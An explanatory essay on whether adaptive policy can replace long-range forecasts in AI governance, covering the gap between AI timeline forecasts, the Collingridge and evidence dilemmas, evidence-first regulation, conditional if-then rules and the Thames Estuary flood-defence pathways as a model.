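# How far adaptive policy can replace long-range forecasts in AI governance

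## What adaptive policy is and what it is meant to replace

Under adaptive policy, a government adopting a rule also decides how it will later revise that rule, and sets up monitoring and a procedure for making the change. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, found American agencies already working this way on air pollution, aircraft safety and drug safety.

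A legislator who votes on an AI bill this year must decide what to require of the technology, even though people disagree about what it will be like in five years. Legislators can pick a long-range forecast, meaning one about the state of AI several years ahead or more, and write the law to fit it. Under adaptive policy, they instead rely on short-horizon forecasts, which anyone can check within about a year, and keep the law easy to change.

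### How far apart the forecasts are

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI and employ the world's best human team. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

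The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presented the other forecast in June, drawn from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of it coming by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of about 20 percent for such a system by 2039.

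The two groups define their milestones differently. The panel's milestone requires a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in it. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces, and it must be on sale, so one that a company kept in-house would not count. These conditions may explain a few years of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain two decades, especially since Lifland and colleagues give the earlier date for a milestone that requires more skill, matching top experts rather than the 90th percentile.

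Some of the gap must come from timing. The panel answered in April and May. Lifland and colleagues wrote half a year later, and were influenced most by a new estimate from METR, which tests AI models, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. Forecasts of this kind can change faster than a legislature can pass a bill. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group of forecasters, had already brought one member's date for the automation of software engineering forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. Legislators hear these numbers directly from forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026.

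The broadest scientific review does not settle the matter either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, found that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. AI policy has all three problems. Forecasters disagree about whether AI that does AI research will speed up its own improvement (the model) and about timelines (the probabilities). They and everyone else also disagree about how much delay in AI's benefits a given gain in safety is worth (the values). More data may narrow the first two disagreements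 but will do much less to narrow the third.

Adaptive policy is meant to replace what RAND calls "predict-then-act", in which policymakers first settle what the future holds and then choose the policy that suits it. A policy chosen this way can be excellent if the prediction holds and bad if it fails. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Council, describes a case. In 2012 the US government set fuel-economy targets for cars out to 2025, partly to protect drivers from rising fuel prices. By 2016 oil was much cheaper than the government had expected, and the cost-benefit case for the targets was in doubt, but the government had already scheduled a mid-term review for 2017.

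Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that advice built on predictions can often undermine public trust and lead to worse decisions. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed an alternative in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts should ask which actions today serve long-term interests across a wide range of futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. The answer is often a strategy that can be revised later.

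### The parts of an adaptive policy

An adaptive policy needs a provisional rule, monitoring, a standard for revision, and someone with the power to revise it. American limits on airborne particles, which McCray and colleagues regard as the most fully developed case, have all four.

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of particles in outdoor air. This rule is provisional because the Act requires a new scientific review every five years. The EPA monitors air quality across the country, and Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on gaps in knowledge that the coming reviews would have to address. The standard for revision is whether the limit prevents pollution from harming health. The head of the agency decides whether to revise the limit after staff have summarised the science and a committee of outside specialists has checked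 the summary. The EPA has also changed what it measures. It began with visible smoke, moved to particles under 10 micrometres across when studies tied smaller particles to illness, and later added limits for particles of 2.5 micrometres.

A policy needs all four to adapt. Without monitoring, a review has nothing new to consider. Each review also reopens the whole political dispute unless policymakers have agreed beforehand on a standard for what findings would justify a change. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, recommends that policymakers provide for revision and rollback from the start, so that changing a policy is no longer exceptional or politically difficult. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, focuses mostly on monitoring, and GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it as a law that aims to generate evidence for later policy.

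Adaptive policy starts with action, although critics sometimes take it for a polite form of delay. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes it as acting on the best evidence available, saying openly what is uncertain, watching the results and revising controls as evidence accumulates. A government that delays, by contrast, has no rule in force and may have nobody collecting the evidence it says it is waiting for.

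Adaptive policy is harder to distinguish from ordinary amendment, since a legislature can amend any law whenever it likes. McCray and colleagues observe that, in practice, change often comes only after a rule has failed to prevent a visible disaster or its opponents have weakened its legitimacy. They count a programme as planned adaptation only if it has both a prior commitment to re-examine the policy from scratch and an organised effort to gather new facts for that purpose. This excludes agencies that change rules without studying their effects, as well as those that study the effects but change nothing. The US highway safety agency, for instance, produced reports on how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case where the reports had been used to adjust a rule.

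Rules tend to stay as they are once adopted. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) attributes this to the effort of reaching agreement in the first place and to institutions that prefer stability to revision. IRGC gives the example of a requirement for extra metal in cast parts, which regulators introduced because nobody was sure how strong castings were. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement is still in place.

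Lawmakers have several devices for building revision into a statute:

- A **sunset clause** ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Some American tax breaks for wind and solar power work this way.
- A **review clause** requires someone to re-examine a law on a set date but leaves it in force meanwhile, as with the five-year reviews of air standards.
- A **conditional rule** is one that lawmakers adopt now but that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. The measurable condition that brings it into force is its **trigger**.
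- **Staged approval** grants permission in steps, each depending on evidence from the step before. European regulators have tried this with medicines.

A trigger for AI policy might use a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take a skilled human. For example, a law could require outside security testing of any model whose time horizon exceeds a stated number of hours.

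The drawback of all these devices is that companies invest more readily under stable rules, and IRGC warns that the prospect of revision can discourage them from investing. This is the reason to plan the adaptation in advance. A company that knows when a review will come and what evidence will count in it can prepare for a change even if it cannot predict its direction.

### Too early and too late

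Three older ideas explain why legislators find the timing so hard. People often run them together, although they describe different troubles.

The "pacing problem" is that technology changes quickly and law slowly, so laws are always catching up, according to *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the slowness as structural, a result of how legal institutions work. One measure of this delay is the response lag, the time from the first sign of a problem to a changed rule that people are following. The lag includes the time it takes to notice the problem, pass an amendment and get companies to comply.

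The Collingridge dilemma, described in *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980), is that society can steer a technology while it is young but cannot yet tell what its effects will be. As *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, people and firms have built so much around the technology that change is slow and expensive. This process of becoming steadily harder to change is called lock-in. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but do little for this one, because lawmakers acting early would still not know the technology's effects. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) suggests that the dilemma may be more apparent in AI than anywhere else, because the social risks are hard to forecast until companies have deployed the systems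 at scale.

Collingridge thought society could respond to the dilemma by making decisions under ignorance reversible, correctable and flexible, rather than by predicting better. Society could then still control a technology after it had spread. This anticipated much of the present case for adaptive policy. His case studies also show that entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale make a mature technology rigid, which makes his remedy harder to apply. At least two of these obstacles, competition and scale, are present in frontier AI.

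The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting early on weak evidence and acting late on strong evidence. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chairs, described the risks of each. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. Waiting may leave society unprepared or, if capabilities leap suddenly, make it impossible to reduce the harm. The 2026 edition added that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

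Collingridge worried about technology becoming locked in, but a rule can lock in too, as the one about castings did. If governments could reliably undo their mistakes, acting early on weak evidence would be much less risky, which would mostly resolve that half of the evidence dilemma. Easy revision helps far less with the other half. A government that has waited too long may face an irreversible choice, one that it cannot undo later or can undo only with far more difficulty, and a review clause will not help it then. Option value is economists' term for the extra worth of a choice that leaves others open while information is still arriving. Both a provisional rule and waiting can have option value, but only as long as the other choices stay open.

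### What a long-range forecast does for policy

Whether governments can do without long-range forecasts depends on what they use them for. The three uses are easier to judge separately.

Policymakers can use a forecast to decide when to act. If AI that automates research is expected in 2027, a law that takes effect in 2030 will come too late. If it is expected in 2050, the same law may be decades early and written for systems that will no longer exist. This is the most demanding use of a forecast, because the forecaster has to get the year roughly right as well as the event.

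A forecast can also help a government choose which dangers to prepare for. An agency deciding whether to hire specialists in biological weapons, cyberattacks or the labour market needs some view of what AI will be able to do. It can prepare using methods that don't require predicting when those capabilities will arrive. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* would make adaptive regulation the default for new technologies and add scenario planning for extreme risks, so that regulators consider possible disasters in advance. The OECD's *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies* recommends tracking AI incidents for weak signals of what is coming.

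The remaining use of forecasts is to justify costs that people must pay now. Suppose a protective measure costs C and saves S if the danger arrives while the measure still works. It is worth paying for when the chance of the danger, p, is greater than C divided by S. For simplicity, take the danger to be the arrival of very capable AI by 2039, and ignore differences in how the forecasts define it. The panel's answers put p at about 20 percent. Lifland and colleagues must put it well above that, since they already give 35 to 65 percent for the period before 2028. A measure that costs 1 percent of what it would save is worth buying on either forecast, so a legislator doesn't need to choose between them. One that costs 30 percent of what it would save is worth buying only if Lifland and colleagues are nearer the truth.

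A single forecast often serves all three purposes. Lifland and colleagues infer from their dates that it is urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development. That conclusion sets a time to act and calls for a very large sacrifice now. They also name two dangers, that companies cannot yet align such a system with human intentions and that China could steal its training recipe. Someone who rejects the 2027 date might still accept these dangers and support better security against theft while opposing a pause.

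The three main views on adaptive policy differ over which of these uses governments can drop. Those who would revise rules as evidence arrives think that good monitoring and frequent revision can largely replace long-range forecasts in all of these uses. Those who would write conditional rules in advance want triggers to replace the date, but they still need to anticipate the dangers to decide what the triggers should measure. Those who hold that long-range forecasts remain necessary point to protections that take years to build and to irreversible choices, and conclude that governments will have to make some large sacrifices based on a forecast, even a poor one.

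## The case for revising rules as evidence arrives

People who want governments to rely mainly on revising rules argue that long-range forecasts about AI are too unreliable to write laws from, and that laws based on them tend to stay in force after the forecasts prove wrong. They say officials can learn more, at less cost, by watching what happens once people are using a technology. They conclude that governments should shift effort from predicting to learning.

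Revising rules as evidence arrives doesn't require agencies to give up forecasting. In *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026), Steven Wegener of the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets out a procedure for American agencies and still calls forecasting "a critical directional tool". He complains that agencies make many predictions but do very little checking.

### Why forecasts make a poor basis for rules

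Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, defend the first step in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change society profoundly but gradually, as electricity did. They argue that a sound probability can come from a record of similar events, like the one insurers use for car accidents, or from a precise model, like the one a poker player uses to work out the odds. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, so a forecaster who gives it a 10 percent chance is reporting a personal judgement, and these judgements often differ by orders of magnitude. Cost-benefit analysis also needs an estimate of each policy's effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people can't be sure even whether some policies would make things better or worse.

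Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's social effects are harder to predict than its capabilities. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his social predictions were generally wrong even about direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. Many people also expected AI to manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no sign of it by September 2025. Few foresaw that flattering chatbots would feed some users' delusions.

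Legislators regulate social effects more than capabilities, so this is a good reason to distrust a law written for the society of 2031. It is a weaker reason to ignore forecasts of what AI will be able to do, since Kokotajlo got that part right several years ahead.

The second step is that bad predictions get written into rules. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about how laws categorize uses of AI. A law may label all of hiring or insurance "high-risk", although tasks in these fields range from deciding who gets a job to reading the text on a scanned form. Such a law burdens harmless uses, and its drafters may also misclassify tasks that don't exist yet.

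The best example of a misjudged technology in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) is encryption, but it only half fits. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed compulsory backdoors, fearing that criminals would communicate in secret. Officials plainly misjudged the technology, which went on to make online banking and shopping possible. However, court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, so the rules didn't become permanent.

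For the third step, that observation works better, Wegener cites a review by Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton of thirteen environmental regulations. For nearly 70 percent of them, firms complied in ways that the EPA had not anticipated. The sample is small, but the rules covered fairly familiar industries, and AI regulators can hardly expect to predict compliance better. A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a similar argument about rules that require companies to test a model before releasing it. It objects that such rules look at how developers build a system and how it scores, when what matters is how it behaves once people use it.

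Observation may also save an agency money on analysis, but the overall saving is less clear because the public bears any harm that occurs while the agency is watching. One way to reduce that harm is to limit how many people use the technology at first. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modelled a society that can learn about a new technology's risks over time, and found that such a society does best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

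### Forecasts that nobody used

Even a good forecast helps only if someone acts on it. In *Powerless Predictions*, written a month after *AI 2027* appeared, Leicht argued that the major AI forecasts had drawn a lot of attention but done very little to improve policy work, even among the advocates closest to the forecasters.

His examples come from the campaigns for AI safety policy in 2023 and 2024. Advocates backed laws covering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, even though that measure was becoming less precise, and he thinks this contributed to the veto of California's SB 1047. They failed to foresee how AI's growing economic value would change governments' incentives, and France then steered the international safety summits away from safety. They also didn't foresee that aligning closely with political parties would lead to polarisation, which he connects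 with the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. He argues that people in the same community could have foreseen each of these problems, but almost nobody had the job of turning forecasts into political strategy.

This supports the case for revision because it suggests that better forecasts alone would not produce better laws. But Leicht wants policy organisations to use forecasts more. Under this proposal, each organisation should bet on one narrow prediction, such as job losses coming before catastrophic misuse, and build its alliances and proposals around it. Political openings for AI laws appear suddenly and close quickly, so an organisation has to prepare before it knows which one will come. Some organisations will bet wrongly and become nearly irrelevant, but others will have made different bets.

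Leicht's evidence shows that people neglected forecasts, which doesn't mean the forecasts were useless. Most of it also concerns advocates rather than the agencies that write and enforce rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks* offers more direct evidence about government. It reports that formal technology assessments and environmental impact assessments, which are meant to inform decisions in advance, have rarely done so, because they have drifted towards easier questions or turned into paperwork. It also reports that without usable foresight, environmental regulators often end up trying to catch up with technologies already in use.

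### Adaptive regulation as the default

The law professors Arden Rowell and Jonathan Wiener make the argument a general recommendation in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*. They and Wegener wrote for the same working paper series, which participants discussed at the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Next Frontier* forum in September 2026.

Rowell and Wiener start from four features that emerging technologies often share. Regulators know little about them at first, and the technologies keep changing. They may carry a small chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad. And the people who build or use them may react to regulation by avoiding or opposing it.

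Rowell and Wiener propose adaptive regulation, in which regulators assess a rule's past effects and review it periodically as the technology changes. For firms that dodge rules, they recommend preparing to cope with some harm as well as trying to prevent it.

They treat extreme outcomes separately, saying that regulators should specify the outcome before turning to scenario planning and other ways of dealing with it. Periodic review works poorly for disasters that have never occurred because there is no record of them to review.

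For AI, this exception could cover a great deal. If the main reason to regulate the most capable models is a small chance of catastrophe, the default handles the other reasons but not that one. To specify an extreme outcome, regulators must also judge what AI might do years from now, even if they can leave out the date and perhaps the probability.

### How Evidence-First Regulation would work

American agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of a major rule before they adopt it, but they do much less to check afterwards whether the estimates were right. According to Wegener, agencies put their effort into the estimates because those are the easiest part of the work to document and audit on the day they issue a rule.

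His remedy begins by sorting the questions behind a rule into three groups, which he calls decision states. An agency can reasonably estimate the answers to some questions now, and can learn the answers to others only by observing the rule in operation. The rest are value judgements that data cannot settle.

Wegener applies the framework to a hypothetical rule requiring audits of high-risk AI systems. To see how the sorting might go, suppose the systems decide who gets a loan. The agency could estimate the price of an audit from what auditors already charge. It could not know in advance whether audits would reduce wrongful refusals, so it would have to track the results. How much money to spend to prevent one wrongful refusal is a question of values.

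Four tools then carry the sorting into the rule's official record:

| Tool | What it does | What it might mean for the loan audits |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy over Precision | Tells analysts to stop modelling when more of it would add little useful information | Stop refining the cost estimate once a better figure would not change the decision |
| Adaptive Statement | Turns later review into a plan for learning | Commit to counting wrongful refusals before and after audits begin |
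| Decision-Rule Table | Sets out the value judgements behind the rule | State how the agency weighs wrongful refusals against cost |
| Review Spine | Schedules points at which the agency compares its assumptions with the evidence | Compare the counts with the original expectations after two years |

The right-hand column is illustrative, but it shows why the planning has to come first. An agency that starts counting wrongful refusals after the audits begin has no earlier count to compare them with. Publishing the plan alongside the proposed rule also lets companies and researchers object to the measures or collect their own evidence in time for the review.

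Wegener sees the EPA's air-quality standards as the closest precedent but finds two faults in them. Their value judgements are buried in the scientific record, and their reviews follow a schedule instead of responding to changing conditions. His own Review Spine only partly avoids the second fault, since it also relies on scheduled reviews. Because those reviews are not binding, the Review Spine is easier to adopt under existing law, but an agency could complete every step, learn that its rule was failing, and leave the rule unchanged.

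### Policies that survive a wrong forecast

Wegener's method helps an agency that already has a rule in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor address the earlier problem of what to do when experts hold opposing views of AI's future and seem unlikely to agree. Some expect a superintelligence that could escape human control, while others expect a powerful but ordinary technology.

Compromise doesn't work, they argue, because a measure that helps in one future can do damage in the other. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies, which they call nonproliferation, might help contain a superintelligence. If AI is an ordinary technology, the same restriction concentrates power and leaves many products dependent on the same few models, so that one flaw exposes them all. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, spread the means of defence but would make a superintelligence harder to control.

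Narayanan and Kapoor favor robust policies, meaning ones that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out wrong. The policies they have in mind build resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and should help however AI develops. These policies include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, setting up early warning systems, requiring companies to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

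Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that this can work is computer security. In their 2026 essay, they recall that when malicious programs began spreading across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their software and got better at distributing repairs. Tools that find software flaws faster than any human have been free to download for years, and defenders gained from them because they knew their own systems better than attackers did. The transition was still rough, and for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring similar trouble to hospitals, schools and power grids, and want governments to pay now to defend them.

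One proposal for countering biological weapons is better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, which would help whether or not a would-be attacker had used AI. Restricting AI models may help for only months before open models catch up.

People with opposite forecasts have agreed on some policies. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor 2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for Asterisk with *AI 2027* authors, describes near-term policy priorities that the two groups share despite disagreeing about the long run. This is fair evidence that legislators can do useful things without settling who is right. It is little evidence of whether those things are enough, and people who expect superintelligence soon generally want much more.

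One important part of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme is also not robust, because it depends on a forecast that uncontrollable superintelligence is not close. They recommend promoting competition and open models, "cautiously" and for now, while admitting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Governments should be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

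### Whether the mistakes are survivable

Revising rules as evidence arrives works only if society is still able to change them when it does. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the *AI 2027* team at AI Futures Project, argues that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and then become capable enough to overturn any current estimate of its limits. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues from the same group gave 2027 as the likely date for a superhuman AI researcher, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. On that timetable, a yearly review meant to catch such a system might happen only once before it arrives.

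Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that AI does good and harm when people deploy it, and that developing it is only the first of many steps. Companies then have to build products, and organisations have to change how they work. Governments can step in at many points during this process. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

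This is a serious answer for job losses, where adoption takes time. It is weaker for attacks, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. For attacks, they rely on defenders keeping up. They also accept that if their general picture is wrong, it is more likely to be wholly wrong than slightly wrong. A policy that depends on small corrections would then be likely to fail.

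Kolt (2024) raises the same objection from a legal perspective, citing COVID-19 as a case where overlooking a rare catastrophe proved harmful. One way to limit the damage is to sort decisions by how hard they are to undo. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends that public bodies classify each use of AI partly by whether its errors are reversible. An office could then experiment freely with software that drafts letters and be much stricter about software that decides criminal cases.

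### Whether anyone sees the evidence and acts on it

Some harms are hard to observe even as they happen. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* describes how companies adjust to a rule by moving risky activity where regulators look less closely. Recorded compliance rises while the harm continues elsewhere, and regulators who review only compliance will conclude that the rule is working.

Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge large gaps in the evidence. Researchers know very little about how criminals and other attackers use AI, and the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it includes only incidents that journalists chose to cover. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on these gaps and require monitoring, and they would judge every AI policy partly by how much evidence it produces.

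A harder problem is deciding what the evidence would have to show. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make readers more sceptical of their view, because the view concerns AI's effects and not its capabilities. This is consistent, but it means that rapid progress in the laboratory, the earliest evidence anyone is likely to get, counts for little until the effects appear. They have joined efforts to agree with their opponents on indicators that could help settle the matter, and revising rules as evidence arrives depends heavily on such indicators. Supporters of conditional rules would go further and write the indicators into law.

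Someone then has to change the rule, and the view's own supporters are pessimistic about that. Narayanan and Kapoor say that vetoes and procedures accumulated over decades have made it hard for the American government to act, and they call its record on resilience "underwhelming". In May 2026 they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. Their programme requires more of government than nonproliferation does, because Congress must provide money and many agencies must cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

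*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* objects that the EU's AI Act lists technological change as a ground for revision but lets the European Commission decide whether to propose one, and gives no independent agency the power to start the process.

American agencies may now have a stronger motive to check their rules. The Federal Reserve (2025) points to two Supreme Court decisions. One allows a company to challenge a rule within six years of first becoming subject to it, even if the rule is much older. The other ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. An agency will find a rule easier to defend if it can show that the rule does more good than harm, so it has a reason to collect evidence, though mainly evidence in favour of the rules it already has. Data Foundation also thinks the decisions make reviews essential, but finds that agencies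 still struggle to carry them out after decades of official encouragement.

### Learning and waiting

Critics suspect, with some reason, that adaptive policy amounts to "wait and see". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI", meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. According to the paper, opponents of regulation made similar appeals for evidence in the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, and these appeals delayed regulation.

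Narayanan and Kapoor reject the charge. They write that their point "is not 'nothing to see here, move along'". They think AI challenges governments more than a predictable technology would, because its effects are so hard to foresee. In their view, governments should already be strengthening defences and gathering evidence, before they know which harms will come. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* sides with the critics but reaches a similar conclusion, that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence about AI's risks.

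A practical test of whether a government is learning or just waiting is what it will know next year that it would not have found out anyway. A government that requires companies to report incidents will have those reports, while one that only announces that the evidence is not yet in will have whatever companies and journalists happen to publish, and can use the same excuse again. By this test, Casado's position is waiting, unless he adds a way to find out what the marginal risks are. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes that rapid technological change calls for rapid lawmaking, so it does not support a programme of frequent revision.

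A government that plans to revise its rules as it learns can start with strict rules as easily as with lenient ones. Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards lenient ones. In their 2026 essay, they argue that a government needs stronger justification to restrict people because of harms that have not yet occurred, and stronger still to restrict toolmakers instead of those who misuse the tools. Wiener's *Risk Regulation and Future Learning* (2017) notes that where harm may be irreversible, it can make sense to act first and study afterwards. Both the European Commission and the French constitution treat precautionary measures as provisional. A government could therefore restrict a dangerous capability now and relax the restriction as evidence comes in. The choice between starting strict and starting lenient depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, which evidence from today's systems may not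 reveal.

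## The case for writing conditional rules in advance

A government that revises its rules as it learns still has to agree on each revision after the evidence comes in, perhaps during a crisis. Supporters of conditional rules want legislators to reach agreement earlier, by listing the developments that could matter, deciding how to respond to each one, and passing the responses into law with triggers that put them into effect. Legislators would not have to predict which developments will happen, or when.

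Conditional rules ought to make agreement easier. As Karnofsky argued in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), people can adopt such rules without agreeing on whether major AI risks are imminent, as long as they agree that certain situations would call for certain protections. A legislator who expects superhuman AI in 2027 could vote for the same rule as one who expects it in 2050, and they would disagree only about when the rule would first apply.

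Much of the practical experience with this approach comes from flood defence, where planners have to build for sea levels that nobody can predict. *AI under great uncertainty* suggested in 2021 that AI policymakers could borrow some of the same methods.

### Finding where a policy fails

Robust decision making is a way to test a policy before anyone adopts it. Analysts use it to address Lempert, Popper and Bankes's question of which actions work well across a wide range of futures. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts run many computer experiments to produce a set of scenarios, then test candidate actions against all of them.

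Suppose a legislature is considering a law that requires security tests for any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Analysts first list what they don't know, such as how quickly computing will get cheaper, how many companies will build such models, and how soon freely downloadable models will match them. They give each unknown a range of values instead of a best guess, and combine the values into hundreds of possible futures. They then use a simulation to estimate how well the law would work in each future, for example how many dangerous models would go untested. Finally, they work out what the futures with poor results have in common.

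The analysts might find that the law works well except where developers learn to build equally dangerous models with much less computing power. Legislators could then add a test of what a model can do, and the analysts would repeat the exercise. Such a finding would have helped the advocates who backed computing thresholds in 2023 and 2024.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends writing conditional rules for AI in advance. One reason is that policymakers who start from a forecast may deadlock over its assumptions.

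The results depend on the computer model, however. Engineers understand fairly well how water gets over a wall, but there is no comparably reliable model of how AI affects jobs or crime. Analysts also have to decide which failures are plausible enough to fix, which is a loose kind of forecast, though much easier than predicting the year something will happen.

### Adding triggers and deadlines

Robust decision making shows planners what could go wrong with a policy. They then need a way to notice when the policy is going wrong and a plan for what to do next. Haasnoot and colleagues combined two older methods to provide both, and called the result dynamic adaptive policy pathways.

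Planners first set their objectives and a basic plan. They deal immediately with problems they can foresee, such as likely side effects. For the rest, they choose signposts, which are pieces of information that show whether the plan is still working, and set a trigger for each one. They also prepare responses in advance to defend the plan, correct it or exploit an unexpected opportunity. If the plan's assumptions have clearly failed, planners reassess all of it.

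The method separates the conditions under which a measure no longer meets its objective from the date when those conditions arrive. Haasnoot and colleagues call the conditions an "adaptation tipping point" and the date the measure's "sell-by date". A flood wall that can cope with 50 centimetres of sea-level rise reaches its tipping point at that level, whatever the year. Its sell-by date depends on the scenario. It is a century away if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, and fifty years away if the sea rises 10 millimetres a year.

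A bad forecast does less damage to a plan with conditional rules than to one built around a single expected future. *A history of futures*, a review of Dutch water policy studies, notes that when new scenarios come out, planners have to update only the timing of a tipping point. Haasnoot and colleagues add that a rough estimate of the timing is good enough, such as "within 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest."

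Planners then draw the possible sequences of measures as a diagram that looks like a metro map. In one example, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four measures could replace it. The map shows that Measures A and D would work for the next hundred years in every scenario. Measure C would also last that long, except in one scenario. Measure B would last only about five years before planners had to switch to one of the others. A scorecard alongside the map compares the costs and side effects of each route.

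The map also helps planners see how long they can wait. *Adaptive flood risk management planning based on a comprehensive flood risk conceptualisation* describes the approach as identifying the earliest and latest times to switch from one measure to another. The latest time comes well before the tipping point if the next measure takes years to build.

### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river in east London, which the Environment Agency closes when it expects a dangerously high tide. The barrier and some 330 kilometres of walls and embankments are part of a system that protects about 1.4 million people. In 2002 the agency began planning how to keep the system working to the end of the century, and it published the *TE2100 Plan* in 2012.

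*Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* (Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Environment Agency planned London's flood defences without knowing how fast the sea would rise. The agency drew up its main programme for a 90-centimetre rise in water levels by 2100, but also prepared options for a worst case of 2.7 metres. The main choice was whether to upgrade the Thames Barrier or build a new one further downstream. Under the government's climate guidance, the new arrangements had to be ready by 2070, and the two leading options required the same work until then, so the agency could start without choosing between them. It could also put off the most expensive part, since it expected to spend £1.5 billion in the first 25 years and £6 to 7 billion after 2050.

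The agency chose ten indicators to monitor, which it also called "triggers for change", ranging from the average sea level to the condition of the walls and public attitudes to flood risk. If an indicator changes faster than expected, the agency brings the related work forward, and if it changes more slowly, the work can wait. If the change is large enough, the agency switches to a different option. *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that the agency monitors the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten, but can review the plan sooner if something changes quickly.

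Keeping the options open costs money. The plan recommends building walls on foundations strong enough to carry higher walls later, which raises the initial cost. The agency also needs rights to land for every option until it picks one, in a part of England where land is in high demand.

The first full revision came in 2023. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what the agency changed:

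| | 2012 plan | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for choosing the barrier's long-term future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Chosen option in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Time needed to plan upgrades downstream | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

The agency moved the barrier decision forward because it had allowed too little time to plan, approve and build the new defences. The year London needs them stayed the same. The agency also reopened options it had ranked below its two favourites, because their costs and benefits now looked much closer.

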